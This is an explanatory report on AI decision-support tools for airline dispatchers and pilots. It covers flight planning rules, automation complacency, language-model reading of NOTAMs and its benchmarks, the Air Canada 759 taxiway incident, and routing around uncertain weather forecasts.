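# Decision-support AI for flight operators and the problem of automation complacency

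## How flights are planned and where decision-support tools enter

Decision-support AI for flight operators is software that helps airlines, charter companies and other organisations that fly aircraft plan and monitor their flights. It reads notices about closed runways and new obstacles, checks routes against the weather, calculates fuel and take-off limits, and flags the flights that need a person's attention. Much of it is conventional software that searches many possible plans for the cheapest acceptable one. In 2026 vendors also offered AI agents and links to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

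The main users of these tools are pilots and dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. Automation complacency means that they check an automated system less than the task requires, and so miss its failures or notice them late. The problem arises because the software usually works well, so a dispatcher who has seen a tool produce a thousand good plans has little reason, on an ordinary day, to check the next one closely.

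### From schedule to landing

For a scheduled flight by a twin-engine jet from Seattle to Chicago, the timetable fixes the airports and departure time, and other departments supply the aircraft, crew and load. The dispatcher must check whether these fit together. *Automation and the Dispatcher* (Jansen, 2016), a set of slides from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the checks: whether the aircraft is airworthy, whether any unrepaired defect limits its performance, how many passengers and how much baggage and cargo it will carry, and whether the captain is fit for duty and qualified for the route. Maintenance staff decide which faults can wait for repair, and the dispatcher plans around them.

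The next step is to plan the route. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes the process in *Flight Planning in the Digital Age* (2024). The airline identifies winds, turbulence and storms that could affect the flight, checks which airspace is closed or crowded, develops several possible routes, and compares them on cost, fuel and environmental effect. It then shares the chosen plan with air traffic control.

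That choice may have to change because of the weather or NOTAMs, which are coded notices about temporary hazards or changes, such as a closed runway or a new crane. *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the US regulations), prohibits dispatchers from releasing a flight unless they are "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather along the route. Dispatchers must also give the captain the weather and airport information that could affect safety.

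The forecast determines whether the flight needs an alternate, an airport where it can land if Chicago becomes unusable. A domestic flight needs at least one unless the forecasts show a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet above the airport and visibility of at least 3 miles for the hour before and the hour after arrival. If the weather looks marginal at both Chicago and the first alternate, the dispatcher must name a second. If conditions at Seattle are too poor for the jet to return and land, the plan also needs a take-off alternate within an hour's flight on one engine.

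With the alternates known, the dispatcher can work out the minimum fuel, which for a domestic airline flight is a sum:

*fuel to the destination + fuel from there to the most distant required alternate + fuel for 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption*

The calculation must also account for the wind, expected traffic delays, and an instrument approach and possible missed approach at Chicago. If the trip takes 3 hours 40 minutes and the alternate is 30 minutes farther, the aircraft needs enough fuel for nearly five hours before any allowance for delay.

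Fuel adds weight, and the jet's take-off weight is limited. The maximum weight for leaving Seattle depends on the runway length, the temperature, the wind and the obstacles beyond the runway, which the jet must be able to clear even if an engine fails.

The planning steps depend on one another. Suppose the forecast ceiling at Chicago drops from 2,500 feet to 1,500. The flight now needs an alternate airport, so it must carry more fuel and will be heavier at take-off. If a NOTAM has shortened the runway at Seattle, the airline may have to leave cargo behind. One misread notice at the start can alter every number after it, and the finished plan will look as orderly as a correct one.

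Planning ends with a dispatch release, a legal document that sets out the conditions for the flight. Under eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and the dispatcher sign it only if both believe the flight is safe. Two signatures are required because joint responsibility, with close coordination, is meant to minimize decision errors, according to FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), guidance for inspectors and airline managers.

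Under FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher follows the flight after take-off, passes on new safety information, and cancels or replans the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely. AirlineGeeks' *Airline Dispatchers* (2025) explains that the captain keeps full authority over the aircraft itself. Both must agree to any change that requires an amended release, and whoever amends the release in flight must record it. The airline must be able to connect the dispatcher and the aircraft within four minutes anywhere on the route.

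A dispatcher does this for many flights at once. In its guidance, the FAA warns that an emergency on one flight can increase the workload so much that mistakes endanger the other flights, and it advises airlines to have a colleague ready to take those over.

### Who decides in the United States and in Europe

The two-signature arrangement applies to scheduled US airlines. In "supplemental" operations, which include charters by large aircraft, the captain shares responsibility with the company's director of operations and still cannot authorise the flight alone. The director may delegate the daily tasks to a "flight follower" but remains responsible.

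European rules leave more of the method to the operator. UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.110 Operator responsibilities*, the British copy of the EU rule, requires each operator to have a system of operational control, meaning control over starting, continuing, diverting and ending flights. UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities* says the operations manual should describe who is responsible for each of those decisions. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, states in its *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022) that the rule does not imply a requirement for licensed dispatchers. If an operator monitors its flights from the ground as part of its control system, EASA expects trained dispatchers to do the monitoring and to be briefed on weather, NOTAMs and current flights before each shift.

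One European airline can therefore give its dispatchers a share in the decision, while another has them prepare a plan for the captain to accept or refuse. IATA describes the same split worldwide, between dispatch as "primary decision maker" and dispatch as a support function, and argues for the first as planning systems grow more complex. The difference matters to anyone buying a tool because it determines who can stop a bad plan. A US dispatcher who doubts the software's route can refuse to sign, but one in a support role may only be able to tell the captain, who may first see the plan shortly before departure.

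### Four kinds of work a tool can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model that engineers still use to describe how much of a job a machine does. It divides automated work into four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They separated the four because automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of tasks, and can add new demands for coordination. A designer can automate one kind heavily and another hardly at all.

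Products at all four levels were on sale in 2026. Lido mPilot, an app from the German company Lufthansa Systems, works mostly at the gathering level. It brings charts, documents and live flight updates together on the pilot's device, and the pilot interprets them. ClearNotams works at the analysing level. AIN's *AI Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026) describes it as an AI translation of NOTAMs into clearer language, with the original text kept for verification. Flyways works at the recommending level. WXXI News' *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that it suggests routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who make the choice. Jeppesen Dispatch reaches the acting level. Its vendor, Jeppesen, says it can automate actions and notifications when a flight's route, departure slot or aircraft changes before departure.

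Many products span several levels of automation. Southwest Airlines moved its whole operation to the flight-planning system Flightkeys 5D in October 2024, after starting with its Hawaii flights that June. *Southwest Airlines upgrades flight planning and flight management* (Paine, 2025) gives the airline's own account. Flightkeys sends NOTAM and weather updates to the dispatcher, selects alternates, and creates the entire flight plan. When an alert shows something in the way of a route, the dispatcher can let the software find a way around it. Buyers therefore have to ask how automated each function is, because a single answer for the whole product would not be useful.

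In Southwest's account, the old system created part of the plan automatically, and dispatchers then did the suitability checks by hand. Flightkeys now runs the safety, compliance and suitability checks as it creates the plan. Paine says this saves time and improves compliance, which is plausible because software does not miss checks through fatigue. But the manual check was also a second look by someone who had not produced the plan. If the software has incorrect data about an airport, it may use that data both to build the plan and to approve it.

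### Management by exception, and the market in late 2026

Dispatchers at Southwest watch 40 to 50 flights at a time, and Paine writes that the airline does not want them staring at each one. They can set their screens so that only alerts stand out. This is management by exception, in which software handles the routine flights and people see only the flights or items it flags because it cannot settle them or because they cross a set limit.

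Moelenbrock, in *Are you ready for flight planning 2020?*, had already told a NASA workshop for airlines that control centres would have to manage flights this way as airspace restrictions multiplied. Labour costs also encourage this approach. In *From Reactive to Predictive*, an industry interview in Aviation Week, Zoran Savic said that airlines measure success by the number of flights each dispatcher plans per shift and the number of clicks each dispatch takes.

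Jeppesen's *How Management by Exception helps flight operations teams cut through the noise* describes a dispatcher who has 150 flights, filters for the 10 that the dashboard marks "critical" or "warning", works on those, and lets the other 140 proceed without intervention. Jeppesen offers this as an illustration and gives no measurements from an airline. It presents the older practice of scanning all 150 by hand as slow and prone to error, which is fair, because nobody reads 150 plans with equal care. But the safety of the 140 then depends on how the software chose the 10. In the United States, a dispatcher must still specifically authorise each of the 140 and believe it to be safe, even though the filter leaves much less reason to look at them.

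Lido Flight 4D is one of the most widely used planning systems. Lufthansa Systems' *Lido Flight Planning Solutions* gives its customer base as more than 125 flight operators with over 7,700 aircraft. The product's new core, Integrated Flight Support (IFS), replaces three older modules for automated planning, weather and flight tracking, and in-flight monitoring. According to the company, IFS generates plans based on each airline's objectives and criteria, then keeps monitoring factors that may affect the flight. If IFS cannot resolve a problem, it sends the dispatcher an exception notification. The dispatcher also has an overview of all assigned flights.

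Based on that description, a flight with a problem could go unflagged if IFS does not detect the problem, or if it resolves the problem badly and counts it as resolved. Lufthansa Systems' product page includes no figure for how often either happens, so a buyer would have to ask for one or measure it.

Jeppesen ForeFlight, a former Boeing business, sells the main products on the other side of this market. In April, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) released a version of Jeppesen Dispatch with an exception dashboard, automatic airport suitability checks and expanded automatic dispatch. Its launch customer, Corendon Airlines, flies 31 Boeing 737s and reported savings in fuel, planning time and total cost. These results come from the vendor's announcement and do not show whether Corendon's dispatchers caught more or fewer bad plans.

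The company's more ambitious project is Airflow, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to work through a task in several steps, drawing on data and other software. When Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) announced Airflow in July, it said that the platform bases its recommendations on certified aviation data and provides a record of the inputs, constraints, alternatives and uncertainty behind each one. Both features would help users check a recommendation, but neither guarantees that it is right. A recommendation can be wrong even if it uses the correct runway length, and the record helps only users who open it.

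The first three agents followed in early October. They are the first of hundreds planned, according to *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight* (Daleo, 2026). None of the three plans a flight. AVweb reports that Trip Trading is for crew members who want to swap trips, Target Mastery is for planners who draw up crew schedules, and Augmented Ops Control evaluates an airline's possible responses when an aircraft or crew problem disrupts the day. The company says the agents only make recommendations, and people take any action. It was still looking for airlines to join a development phase, with a broader rollout expected early in 2027, so airlines had little experience with Airflow by the end of 2026. The division of labour may change, because in July the company promised customers as much or as little human control over key decisions as their operations require.

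### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

Researchers use two terms for human errors in using these tools. Automation complacency, defined above, means checking too little, as when a dispatcher with 45 flights sees no alert on one of them and never opens its plan, even though the task required checking it. Automation bias means relying on a tool's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, a dispatcher relies on the software's weather summary without consulting the forecast.

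Either habit can lead to an omission error, in which the user fails to act on a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the software might not flag a NOTAM closing the only suitable runway at the alternate, and the dispatcher might release the flight with that alternate. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice from the tool. The software might recommend a route through a line of thunderstorms, and the dispatcher might accept it even though the radar on the next screen shows the storms.

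*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also found automation bias in experts and in teams, and training or instructions did not prevent it.

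Dispatchers work in nearly the conditions the review describes, with many flights open and phone calls, messages and disruptions competing for their time. Management by exception could ease that load, but it could equally let an airline assign more flights to each desk. An airline that counts flights per dispatcher has a motive to do so.

The finding about teams bears on the two signatures on the release. One signer may catch what the other missed if the captain and the dispatcher each examine the weather and the notices, but if both only read the same software's output and find it reasonable, there may have been only one check. Jansen warns of over-reliance on automation and, in the same slides, also names giving the two different information as a hazard. They therefore need the same facts, and at least one of them needs to have checked the software's output against the underlying weather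 and notices.

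## Reading notices and other flight documents

Before a flight, the dispatcher and the captain review the flight plan, weather reports and forecasts, a list of the aircraft's unrepaired defects, and the NOTAMs for every airport and stretch of airspace the flight may use. The NOTAMs are often the longest of these documents and the hardest to read. Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can turn them into plain English and pick out the ones that seem important. This saves time, but the dispatcher and captain may never read the rest.

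### One notice, field by field

*NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what software has to read with a notice from Denver that uses eleven codes to convey a single fact, a closed runway.

| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Q: region | KZDV | Denver's air traffic control region |
| Q: subject and condition | QMRLC | MR is a runway, LC means closed |
| Q: traffic | IV | Flights under instrument rules and visual rules |
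| Q: purpose | NBO | Needs immediate attention, belongs in pre-flight briefings, affects flight operations |
| Q: scope | A | Concerns an airport, not a route |
| Q: height limits | 000/999 | No particular height |
| Q: position | 3952N10440W005 | Within 5 nautical miles of 39°52′ N, 104°40′ W |
| A: place | KDEN | Denver International Airport |
| B: start | 2301010254 | 1 January 2023, 02:54 UTC |
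| C: end | 2301011200 | 1 January 2023, 12:00 UTC |
| E: text | DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD | The runway with ends 17L and 35R is closed |

The times are in UTC, which aviation uses worldwide. Denver is seven hours behind UTC in winter, so the runway closed at 7:54 pm on New Year's Eve and was due to reopen at 5 am. A reader who mistook the times for local time would think the runway was open for a flight landing at 10 pm.

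Harder notices use more fields. Field D contains a schedule within the overall period, such as 2300 to 0500 daily, and fields F and G set the bottom and top of a block of airspace. An end time marked EST is only an estimate, so the notice stays in force until the authority replaces or cancels it. The text in field E can also be far longer than Denver's. *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a study of notices from around the world, found that texts ranged from 3 to 1,541 words and that some authorities did not follow the international standard consistently.

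### How a long briefing hides the notice that matters

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board descended to about 60 feet over a taxiway at San Francisco, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The crew had clearance to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, had closed at 11 pm for construction. Expecting to see two runways, the pilots took 28R for 28L and the taxiway beside it for 28R. They broke off the landing in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board estimated in its official report, *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), that the A320 cleared the tail of one waiting aircraft by 10 to 20 feet.

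The pilots had two chances to learn about the closure. The NOTAM was in the flight release they received before departure, and it was also in an airport information message sent to the aircraft at 11:21 pm, shortly before the descent. The first officer could not recall reading the NOTAM in the release. The captain recalled seeing it and, in a second interview, said the two pilots had discussed it at the gate in Toronto. They gave it little weight because the captain expected to land before the runway closed. (Both pilots had given different accounts in their first interviews.)

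The crew was scheduled to land three minutes after the closure began. Their aircraft reached Toronto late, and they took off about 49 minutes behind schedule. The delay made the notice much more important than when they first read it, although its wording was the same. NTSB investigators found no evidence that the crew reconsidered it.

The way the notice was presented did not help the crew. According to AeroInside's *Canada A320 at San Francisco on Jul 7th 2017*, it was in the middle of page 9 of a 28-page release. Trescott's *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (2018) cites an estimate from the investigators' public meeting that the crew would have needed 20 minutes to read and understand all the flight's NOTAMs. Air Canada had also recently moved its releases from paper to tablets. The first officer used to circle or highlight important items on paper, but the tablets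 had no way to do this until the airline added one after the incident.

A missed step on the approach chart also contributed to the error. The chart's second page instructed pilots to tune a radio aid that would have shown them they were off the runway's centreline. The first officer missed that step, and the captain's check did not catch the omission. Fatigue was also a factor, since the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. Still, the investigators' finding of probable cause, which Flight Safety Foundation quotes, includes the crew's "ineffective review" of the notices before the flight and during the approach briefing. A better briefing would have removed one cause of the error, though it might not have prevented the error by itself.

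The reading load is heavier on the ground. If the notices for each of a dispatcher's 45 flights took 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take 15 hours. Many notices would recur across flights, but even a third of that time would fill most of a shift. In practice, people skim. Jordan Argument, a flying instructor interviewed in Flight Safety Australia's *NOTAMs*, sees pilots skip notices because of overload, or assume that today's long list is the same as yesterday's.

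The magazine also describes two Australian incidents that software would need to address differently. At Gunnedah, a pilot who had read no notices taxied onto a closed runway and hit an excavation, and the left landing gear collapsed. At Temora, the pilot had read that runway 18 was closed, but changed the arrival plan during the cruise and landed on that runway with workers nearby. A shorter, clearer briefing might have prompted the Gunnedah pilot to read it, but it would not have helped the Temora pilot, who had understood the notice and needed a warning when the plan changed.

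### From coded text to a ranked summary

A tool that reads notices for a particular flight works in steps, and an error at any step carries into the later ones. In an invented notice for a destination airport, runway 10L is closed from 2300 to 0500 each night in March, except to aircraft that give two hours' notice, and the approach lights of runway 10R are out of service all month.

The software first splits the text into separate facts, here a closure and a lighting outage. The typical error is to record the closure but omit the outage. Runway 10R then looks fully equipped, and a dispatcher planning an arrival in fog has no reason to doubt it. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing their models to create a separate record for each runway and each lighting system.

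Next the software extracts the place, the times and any height limits. If it drops the nightly schedule, it will show 10L as closed for all of March and raise a false alarm for every afternoon flight. If it reads UTC as local time, it will show the runway as open during part of the closure. Users will soon report the false alarms, but the wrong hours may go unnoticed until a flight arrives while the runway is closed.

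Some of the information is not in the text. When a notice reports that an approach lighting system is reduced to 300 metres, the software must use a table of international categories to infer that the runway now has only a "basic" system. A notice that closes an airport may not name its runways. Liu and colleagues describe such a case at Choiseul Bay in the Solomon Islands, where typical systems recorded the airport closure but listed no closed runway. A planning program that checks runways one by one could then treat the runway as available.

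The software must then match each notice to the flight, comparing its location with the route and all the airports in the plan, and its times with when the aircraft will be there. At San Francisco, software that used the captain's expected landing time would have discarded the runway closure as irrelevant. The flight's original timetable overlapped with the closure by three minutes, and by the time the aircraft arrived the runway had been closed for almost an hour. So the match needs a margin around the arrival time, and the software has to repeat it whenever the flight is delayed or rerouted, not only when a new notice comes in. AvPlan, an Australian flight-planning app, checks for new notices every five minutes and alerts the pilot to any that affect the plan, but the San Francisco notice was hours old, and the change was in the flight's arrival time.

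Ranking by consequence is the hardest step to get right. A simple rule might put runway closures above taxiway lights. A more sophisticated one might rank a closure lower if the airport has another long runway open, because the flight can still land. That rule would have treated the closure of 28L as minor, since the crew had clearance for 28R. But the closure mattered because it changed what the pilots would see at night, which few ranking rules would take into account. The tool still lists a notice that it ranks too low, but users may not scroll far enough to see it.

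When the software summarises a notice, it most easily loses conditions and exceptions. "Runway 10L closed at night" is short and clear, but it omits the exception for aircraft that give notice. That omission does not harm safety, but the same kind of omission could reduce "closed to wide aircraft" to "some restrictions". In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu and colleagues deliberately instruct the model to treat a partial runway closure as a full one. This is cautious when choosing a runway, but useless for calculating take-off from one that a notice has shortened.

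Each statement in the summary needs a link to the notice it came from. A link fails if it opens a version that the authority has since replaced, or if it opens the airport's whole list and leaves the user to search it. Users can spot a replaced version if the tool displays the notice's number and time of issue beside the summary.

### How well models read notices, and what the scores leave out

*Knots* tests the early steps. Liu and colleagues sampled 12,347 notices from those issued worldwide in 2024, covering 1,484 airports and 194 flight information regions, the blocks into which countries divide airspace for air traffic services. Two expert dispatchers independently recorded the correct value for each field, including values that a reader has to infer. They agreed very closely (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and a third, senior expert settled the differences.

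The researchers then tested five language models, with and without worked examples in the instructions. They scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

An answer counted only if it matched the experts' value exactly. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored best when it received five examples. The table compares it with traditional software that searches for fixed text patterns.

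| Type of notice | Notices in the dataset | Pattern matching, F1 (%) | Gemini-2.5-Flash, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace | 4,286 | 36.5 | 77.4 |
| Ground facilities | 2,928 | 37.2 | 91.7 |
| Landing aids | 1,902 | 35.8 | 96.3 |
| Runways and taxiways | 1,335 | 36.1 | 84.2 |
| Flight hazards | 1,896 | 34.9 | 84.3 |

These were low-cost models from 2025, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026, so the scores are out of date. The order of difficulty may hold for longer. Airspace and hazard notices were long, and the models had to follow about seven rules to interpret one, compared with four or five for a notice about a ground facility or landing aid. Worked examples helped most on hard tasks, raising the score of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, from 55.0% to 81.7% on flight hazards. But the small Qwen3-8B model scored slightly lower on runways with the examples than without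 them.

*NOTAM-Evolve*, by an overlapping team, uses a stricter measure on 10,000 notices, counting a prediction as correct only if every field is correct. This makes its percentages look worse than those in *Knots*, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. For example, a model that got each of five fields right 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole record right only 77% of the time.

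The system is built on a small open model. It looks up the airport's runways and facilities in a database, so it can work out that closing Choiseul Bay also closes runway 07R. The model is trained repeatedly on its own right and wrong answers. The system also rewords each notice five times, reads every version, and takes the majority answer. With the database look-up alone, the original model averaged 45.8%. The training and majority vote raised that to 76.2%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, averaged 82.8%, but the small system did better on runways, with 83.6% against 79.2%. The small system's scores may be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues stopped the training once the model reached a target score on the test notices.

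Both measures count serious and trivial errors equally. Suppose one of the 200 notices in a briefing closes the only runway at the alternate. A model that misses that notice but reads the other 199 correctly scores 99.5%. A model that reads the closure correctly but garbles ten notices about taxiway lights scores 95%, yet is much safer to use. Exact matching can also make a model look worse than it is, because a harmless difference in how it writes a value counts as an error. A model with an F1 of 84% on runway notices may therefore have missed far fewer than 16% of closures, but the score doesn't show how many it missed.

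An experiment in *Knots* shows that a system's overall score can improve even as it misses more important information. The researchers tested software on 500 notices in which an expert had marked important information that the standard fields do not cover, such as a mention of snow. One version found 96% of the marked items (recall), and 84% of what it produced was correct (precision). Liu and colleagues then added a stage in which AI agents criticise each proposal. Precision rose to 92% and F1, which combines the two measures, rose from 89% to 92%. But recall fell to 93%, so the system missed 7% of the marked items instead of 4%. This is a good trade-off for a tool that tidies a database, but it may be a bad one for a tool that decides what a pilot reads.

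A buyer would therefore want a separate figure for how many of the real runway and airport closures in a test the software missed. The sample also has to be large. *Knots* reserves a tenth of its notices for testing, which leaves about 130 on runways and taxiways. Even a model that missed none of those could have a true miss rate of around 2%.

The benchmarks also stop at structured records and do not produce a briefing for a flight. The runway records in *NOTAM-Evolve* have no fields for the start and end of a closure, so other software would have to take those times from fields B, C and D of the notice. Neither study ranked notices for a real route or measured whether dispatchers made better decisions with the output.

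### ClearNOTAMs and Smart NOTAM

Two products on the market in 2026 divide the work of sorting notices differently between software and pilot. ClearNOTAMs, the translation feature that Jeppesen ForeFlight announced in July, leaves most of the sorting to the pilot. According to ForeFlight (2026), it shows a plain-English summary as the main text of each notice, with the coded original one tap away. Pilots can filter notices by category, issuing authority and time, pin the important ones to the top, and collapse others to a single line.

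AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* reports that the company uses several AI models for different types of notice, and that automated checks evaluate each translation before the app displays it. If a translation fails the checks, or a notice is too new to have one, the pilot sees only the original. This fallback is sensible because a missing translation is obvious and the pilot still has the official text. The remaining danger is a fluent but wrong translation that passes the checks. If the checks rely on models similar to the one that produced the translation, they could make the same mistake.

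Pilots can choose to see the original text first and can report a suspected error. A report restores the original for the pilot who made it and goes to the company's review team, but other pilots may keep seeing the faulty version until the team acts. OzRunways, another Australian app, involves a person earlier in the process, with a human editor who can correct its map-based notices, according to Flight Safety Australia.

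ForeFlight says that early testers found notices less daunting, spent much less time on them and felt more confident that they understood them, but its announcement gives no error rate. These results are not evidence of accuracy, because speed and confidence would also rise if the summaries contained mistakes that nobody noticed. ForeFlight's *ClearNOTAMs* (2026) also lists the PDF briefing as the only place where the translations do not appear, so two people preparing the same flight could be reading different texts.

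Smart NOTAM, from the forecasting business The Weather Company, also does some of the ranking. It is part of Maverick Dispatch, a system for airline dispatchers, and the company's *Maverick Dispatch Solution Sheet* (2026) says its summaries "group and prioritize what matters". Flying's *Here’s a Way for Pilots to Avoid NOTAM Fatigue* gives runway closures as an example of what Smart NOTAM puts first. In Aircraft IT (2026), the Italian airline ITA Airways reports that the summaries help its dispatchers filter critical information quickly when an airport has many notices.

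With ClearNOTAMs, a pilot who reads the whole list will at least see every notice, and mainly has to check whether each translation is right. With Smart NOTAM, the dispatcher also depends on the software's ranking of what is important. Checking that ranking means reading the notices it placed low, which is the work the product is meant to save. In AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit*, the company says its safeguards include consistently structured data and continual refinement of the instructions to the model. Both should reduce errors, but a buyer still needs to know how often the software ranks a closure too low.

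### What pilots want, and what the FAA plans to study

For *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs* (2024), Dieter, Sprenger and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt interviewed ten pilots for about an hour each about what they would accept from such a tool. Nine had flown the Airbus A320 family, and one was a beginner with two hours' experience. All said they received too much information. They saw AI sorting as a major relief, and some wanted notices shown on a map and coloured by importance.

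They also wanted to know why the system had made a decision, but without having to question everything again. It is hard to satisfy both wishes because an explanation protects pilots only if they examine it. One participant thought transparency mattered only when regulators approve the system. The pilots said that if they remain accountable, the software should only support them, and three questioned who should answer for its errors.

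The most useful remark in the interviews was that the pre-sorted lists airlines already supplied were not always reliable, so pilots still had to read through the notices again. That second reading is a safeguard. A better tool would remove the reason for it, and pilots who checked less would be more exposed to the errors that remained. The interviews cannot show how much less pilots would check, since Dieter and colleagues had no working tool for them to try, and ten people's expectations are weak evidence of what pilots in general would do.

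Better evidence may eventually come from the FAA. After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB asked the agency to convene human-factors experts, publish guidance on how to organise and prioritise flight information for pilots, and work with airlines to apply it. *Prioritizing Safety-Critical Information in the National Airspace System* (Sanders, 2026) sets out a research plan in response. The plan appeared in March 2026, more than seven years after the recommendation, and has no results yet.

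The plan has four phases. In the first, experienced air traffic controllers will rate types of information on scales such as severity, time sensitivity and how much they would have to change in response. In the second, researchers will run simulations that vary the number of items (from 3–5 up to 15–20), the share that require action (at least 80% or at most 40%), and whether the information arrives before a decision or during the busiest moment. They will measure performance, workload, situational awareness and trust. In the third, they will use the findings to build and test a decision-support tool, and in the fourth they will plan its introduction.

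This design could show whether prioritised information leads people to act correctly, a question *Knots* and *NOTAM-Evolve* leave open. It treats importance as dependent on the moment, as it was at San Francisco, where a delay of less than an hour changed what the notice meant for the flight. Its main weakness is that Sanders leaves out pilots and dispatchers for lack of funding, although the NTSB's recommendation was about pilots and Sanders recommends including them in the research. The largest simulated load, 20 items, is also small compared with a long pre-flight briefing. Controllers handle information as it arrives, with aircraft already on the radar, while a dispatcher may read a notice hours before departure and, if the flight runs late, has to remember it or have software that shows it again.

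## Assessing weather and proposing a route

A notice about a closed runway gives the hours of the closure, but a tool that plans a route around thunderstorms has to use a forecast, which may be wrong. The route the tool recommends depends heavily on how it handles that uncertainty.

### The weather information a tool starts from

Airport weather stations report the current wind, visibility, cloud and temperature, and forecasters predict these conditions for about the next day. Radar shows where rain and hail are falling. Computer models of the atmosphere predict the winds at cruising altitude, which affect flight time and fuel use. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines used to assemble all this by hand for about 20 flights each. A manager there told Kwon, a science journalist, that dispatchers switched between about 19 browser tabs.

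Turbulence in clear air is harder to forecast because radar rarely detects it. Weather models cannot predict it directly either, since the eddies that shake an aircraft are far smaller than the squares into which the models divide the map. Forecasters infer it from the wind and the stability of the air. A classic measure is the Richardson number:

*Ri = N² ÷ S²*

The Richardson number (Ri) is N²/S², where N² measures how strongly the air resists vertical movement and S is the rate at which the wind changes with height. When Ri falls below 0.25, the flow is unstable and turbulence can develop. In *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere*, Foudad, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) added horizontal changes in the wind to the formula. They tested it against more than 247 million automatic reports from airliners, whose onboard software samples the vertical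 wind eight times a second and calculates turbulence intensity every minute. In their case studies, the new version identified 83–98% of moderate or worse turbulence, compared with 54–85% for the old one, with a much smaller rise in false alarms.

Turbulence reports come only from places where aircraft fly. An empty patch on a map of these reports may have smooth air, or dispatchers may have kept their flights out of it.

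Two new US products began mapping turbulence in 2026. A forecast system for icing and turbulence started operating in late March (Merket, 2026, *New aviation weather system improves US air travel efficiency and safety*). It uses a 3-kilometre grid, compared with 13 kilometres in older models (AVweb, *NOAA Introduces Updated Icing and Turbulence Forecast*). In July the National Weather Service launched a turbulence "nowcast", an estimate of present conditions that it updates every 15 minutes from pilot reports, airport reports, lightning, satellites and a short-range model. The agency recommends forecasts for planning a route and the nowcast for decisions in flight, so a tool that supports a flight from planning to landing needs both.

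### From a forecast to a ranked list

In the Seattle to Chicago example, a line of storms lies over the northern plains. The tool first needs candidate routes. Airlines keep "canned" routes for each pair of cities, and newer software can also build routes from scratch.

For each candidate route, the tool predicts when the aircraft will reach each point and looks up the forecast for that time. If the flight leaves in two hours and meets the storms two hours after take-off, the tool needs a forecast for four hours from now. If it used the current radar picture instead, it could rule out a route that will be clear by then or approve one that will be blocked. As with notices, the tool has to repeat the calculation if the flight is delayed.

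The tool then applies limits. It discards routes that cross closed airspace, need more fuel than the aircraft can carry, or pass too close to a forecast storm. It scores the rest with a formula such as:

*cost = fuel burned × fuel price + flight time × cost per minute*

Suppose fuel costs $1 a kilogram and a minute of flight costs $40. A route that takes 3 minutes longer but burns 150 kg less fuel saves $30, but it would cost $30 more if a minute of flight cost $60. The ranking can therefore depend on a price someone in the finance department set, and a dispatcher who sees only the ranking will not know that the top two routes were almost equal.

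A single forecast shows each storm either blocking a route or not. Weather centres also produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions and so show a range of outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts put a storm across the route, the estimated chance of a blockage is 30%.

The tool should test each route against every forecast in the ensemble before combining the results. Averaging the forecasts first can hide a dangerous storm. If half of them put a severe storm on the northern route and half put it on the southern one, the average shows only moderate rain on both.

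Some machine-learned models produce this kind of average by design. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) explains that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible futures, which flattens the peaks. Its output looks like an ordinary weather map, so a routing tool that uses only that map will underestimate the worst weather.

### A gap between two storms

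In an invented example, two storms lie across the route with a gap between them. A wide detour around both always adds 8 minutes. Heading for the gap adds no time if it stays open, but adds 40 minutes if it closes and the aircraft has to turn back and go around. If *p* is the chance that the gap closes, heading for it adds an average of *p* × 40 minutes.

| Chance that the gap closes | Average cost of the gap | Cost of the detour | Lower average delay |
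|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | Gap |
| 20% | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | Equal |
| 30% | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | Detour |

The two routes have the same average delay when the gap has a 20% chance of closing, because 0.2 × 40 minutes equals the detour's 8 minutes. At 30%, the detour is better by 4 minutes on average. But a tool that treats the most likely outcome as certain will calculate no delay for the route through the gap and rank it first. It would do the same at 45%, when the average delay through the gap is 18 minutes.

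Dispatchers would be slow to notice the mistake from experience, because the tool would succeed on most flights even while losing time overall. If the gap has a 30% chance of closing, then over ten such flights it would stay open about seven times, saving 56 minutes in total, and close about three times, losing 96. The airline's net loss would be 40 minutes.

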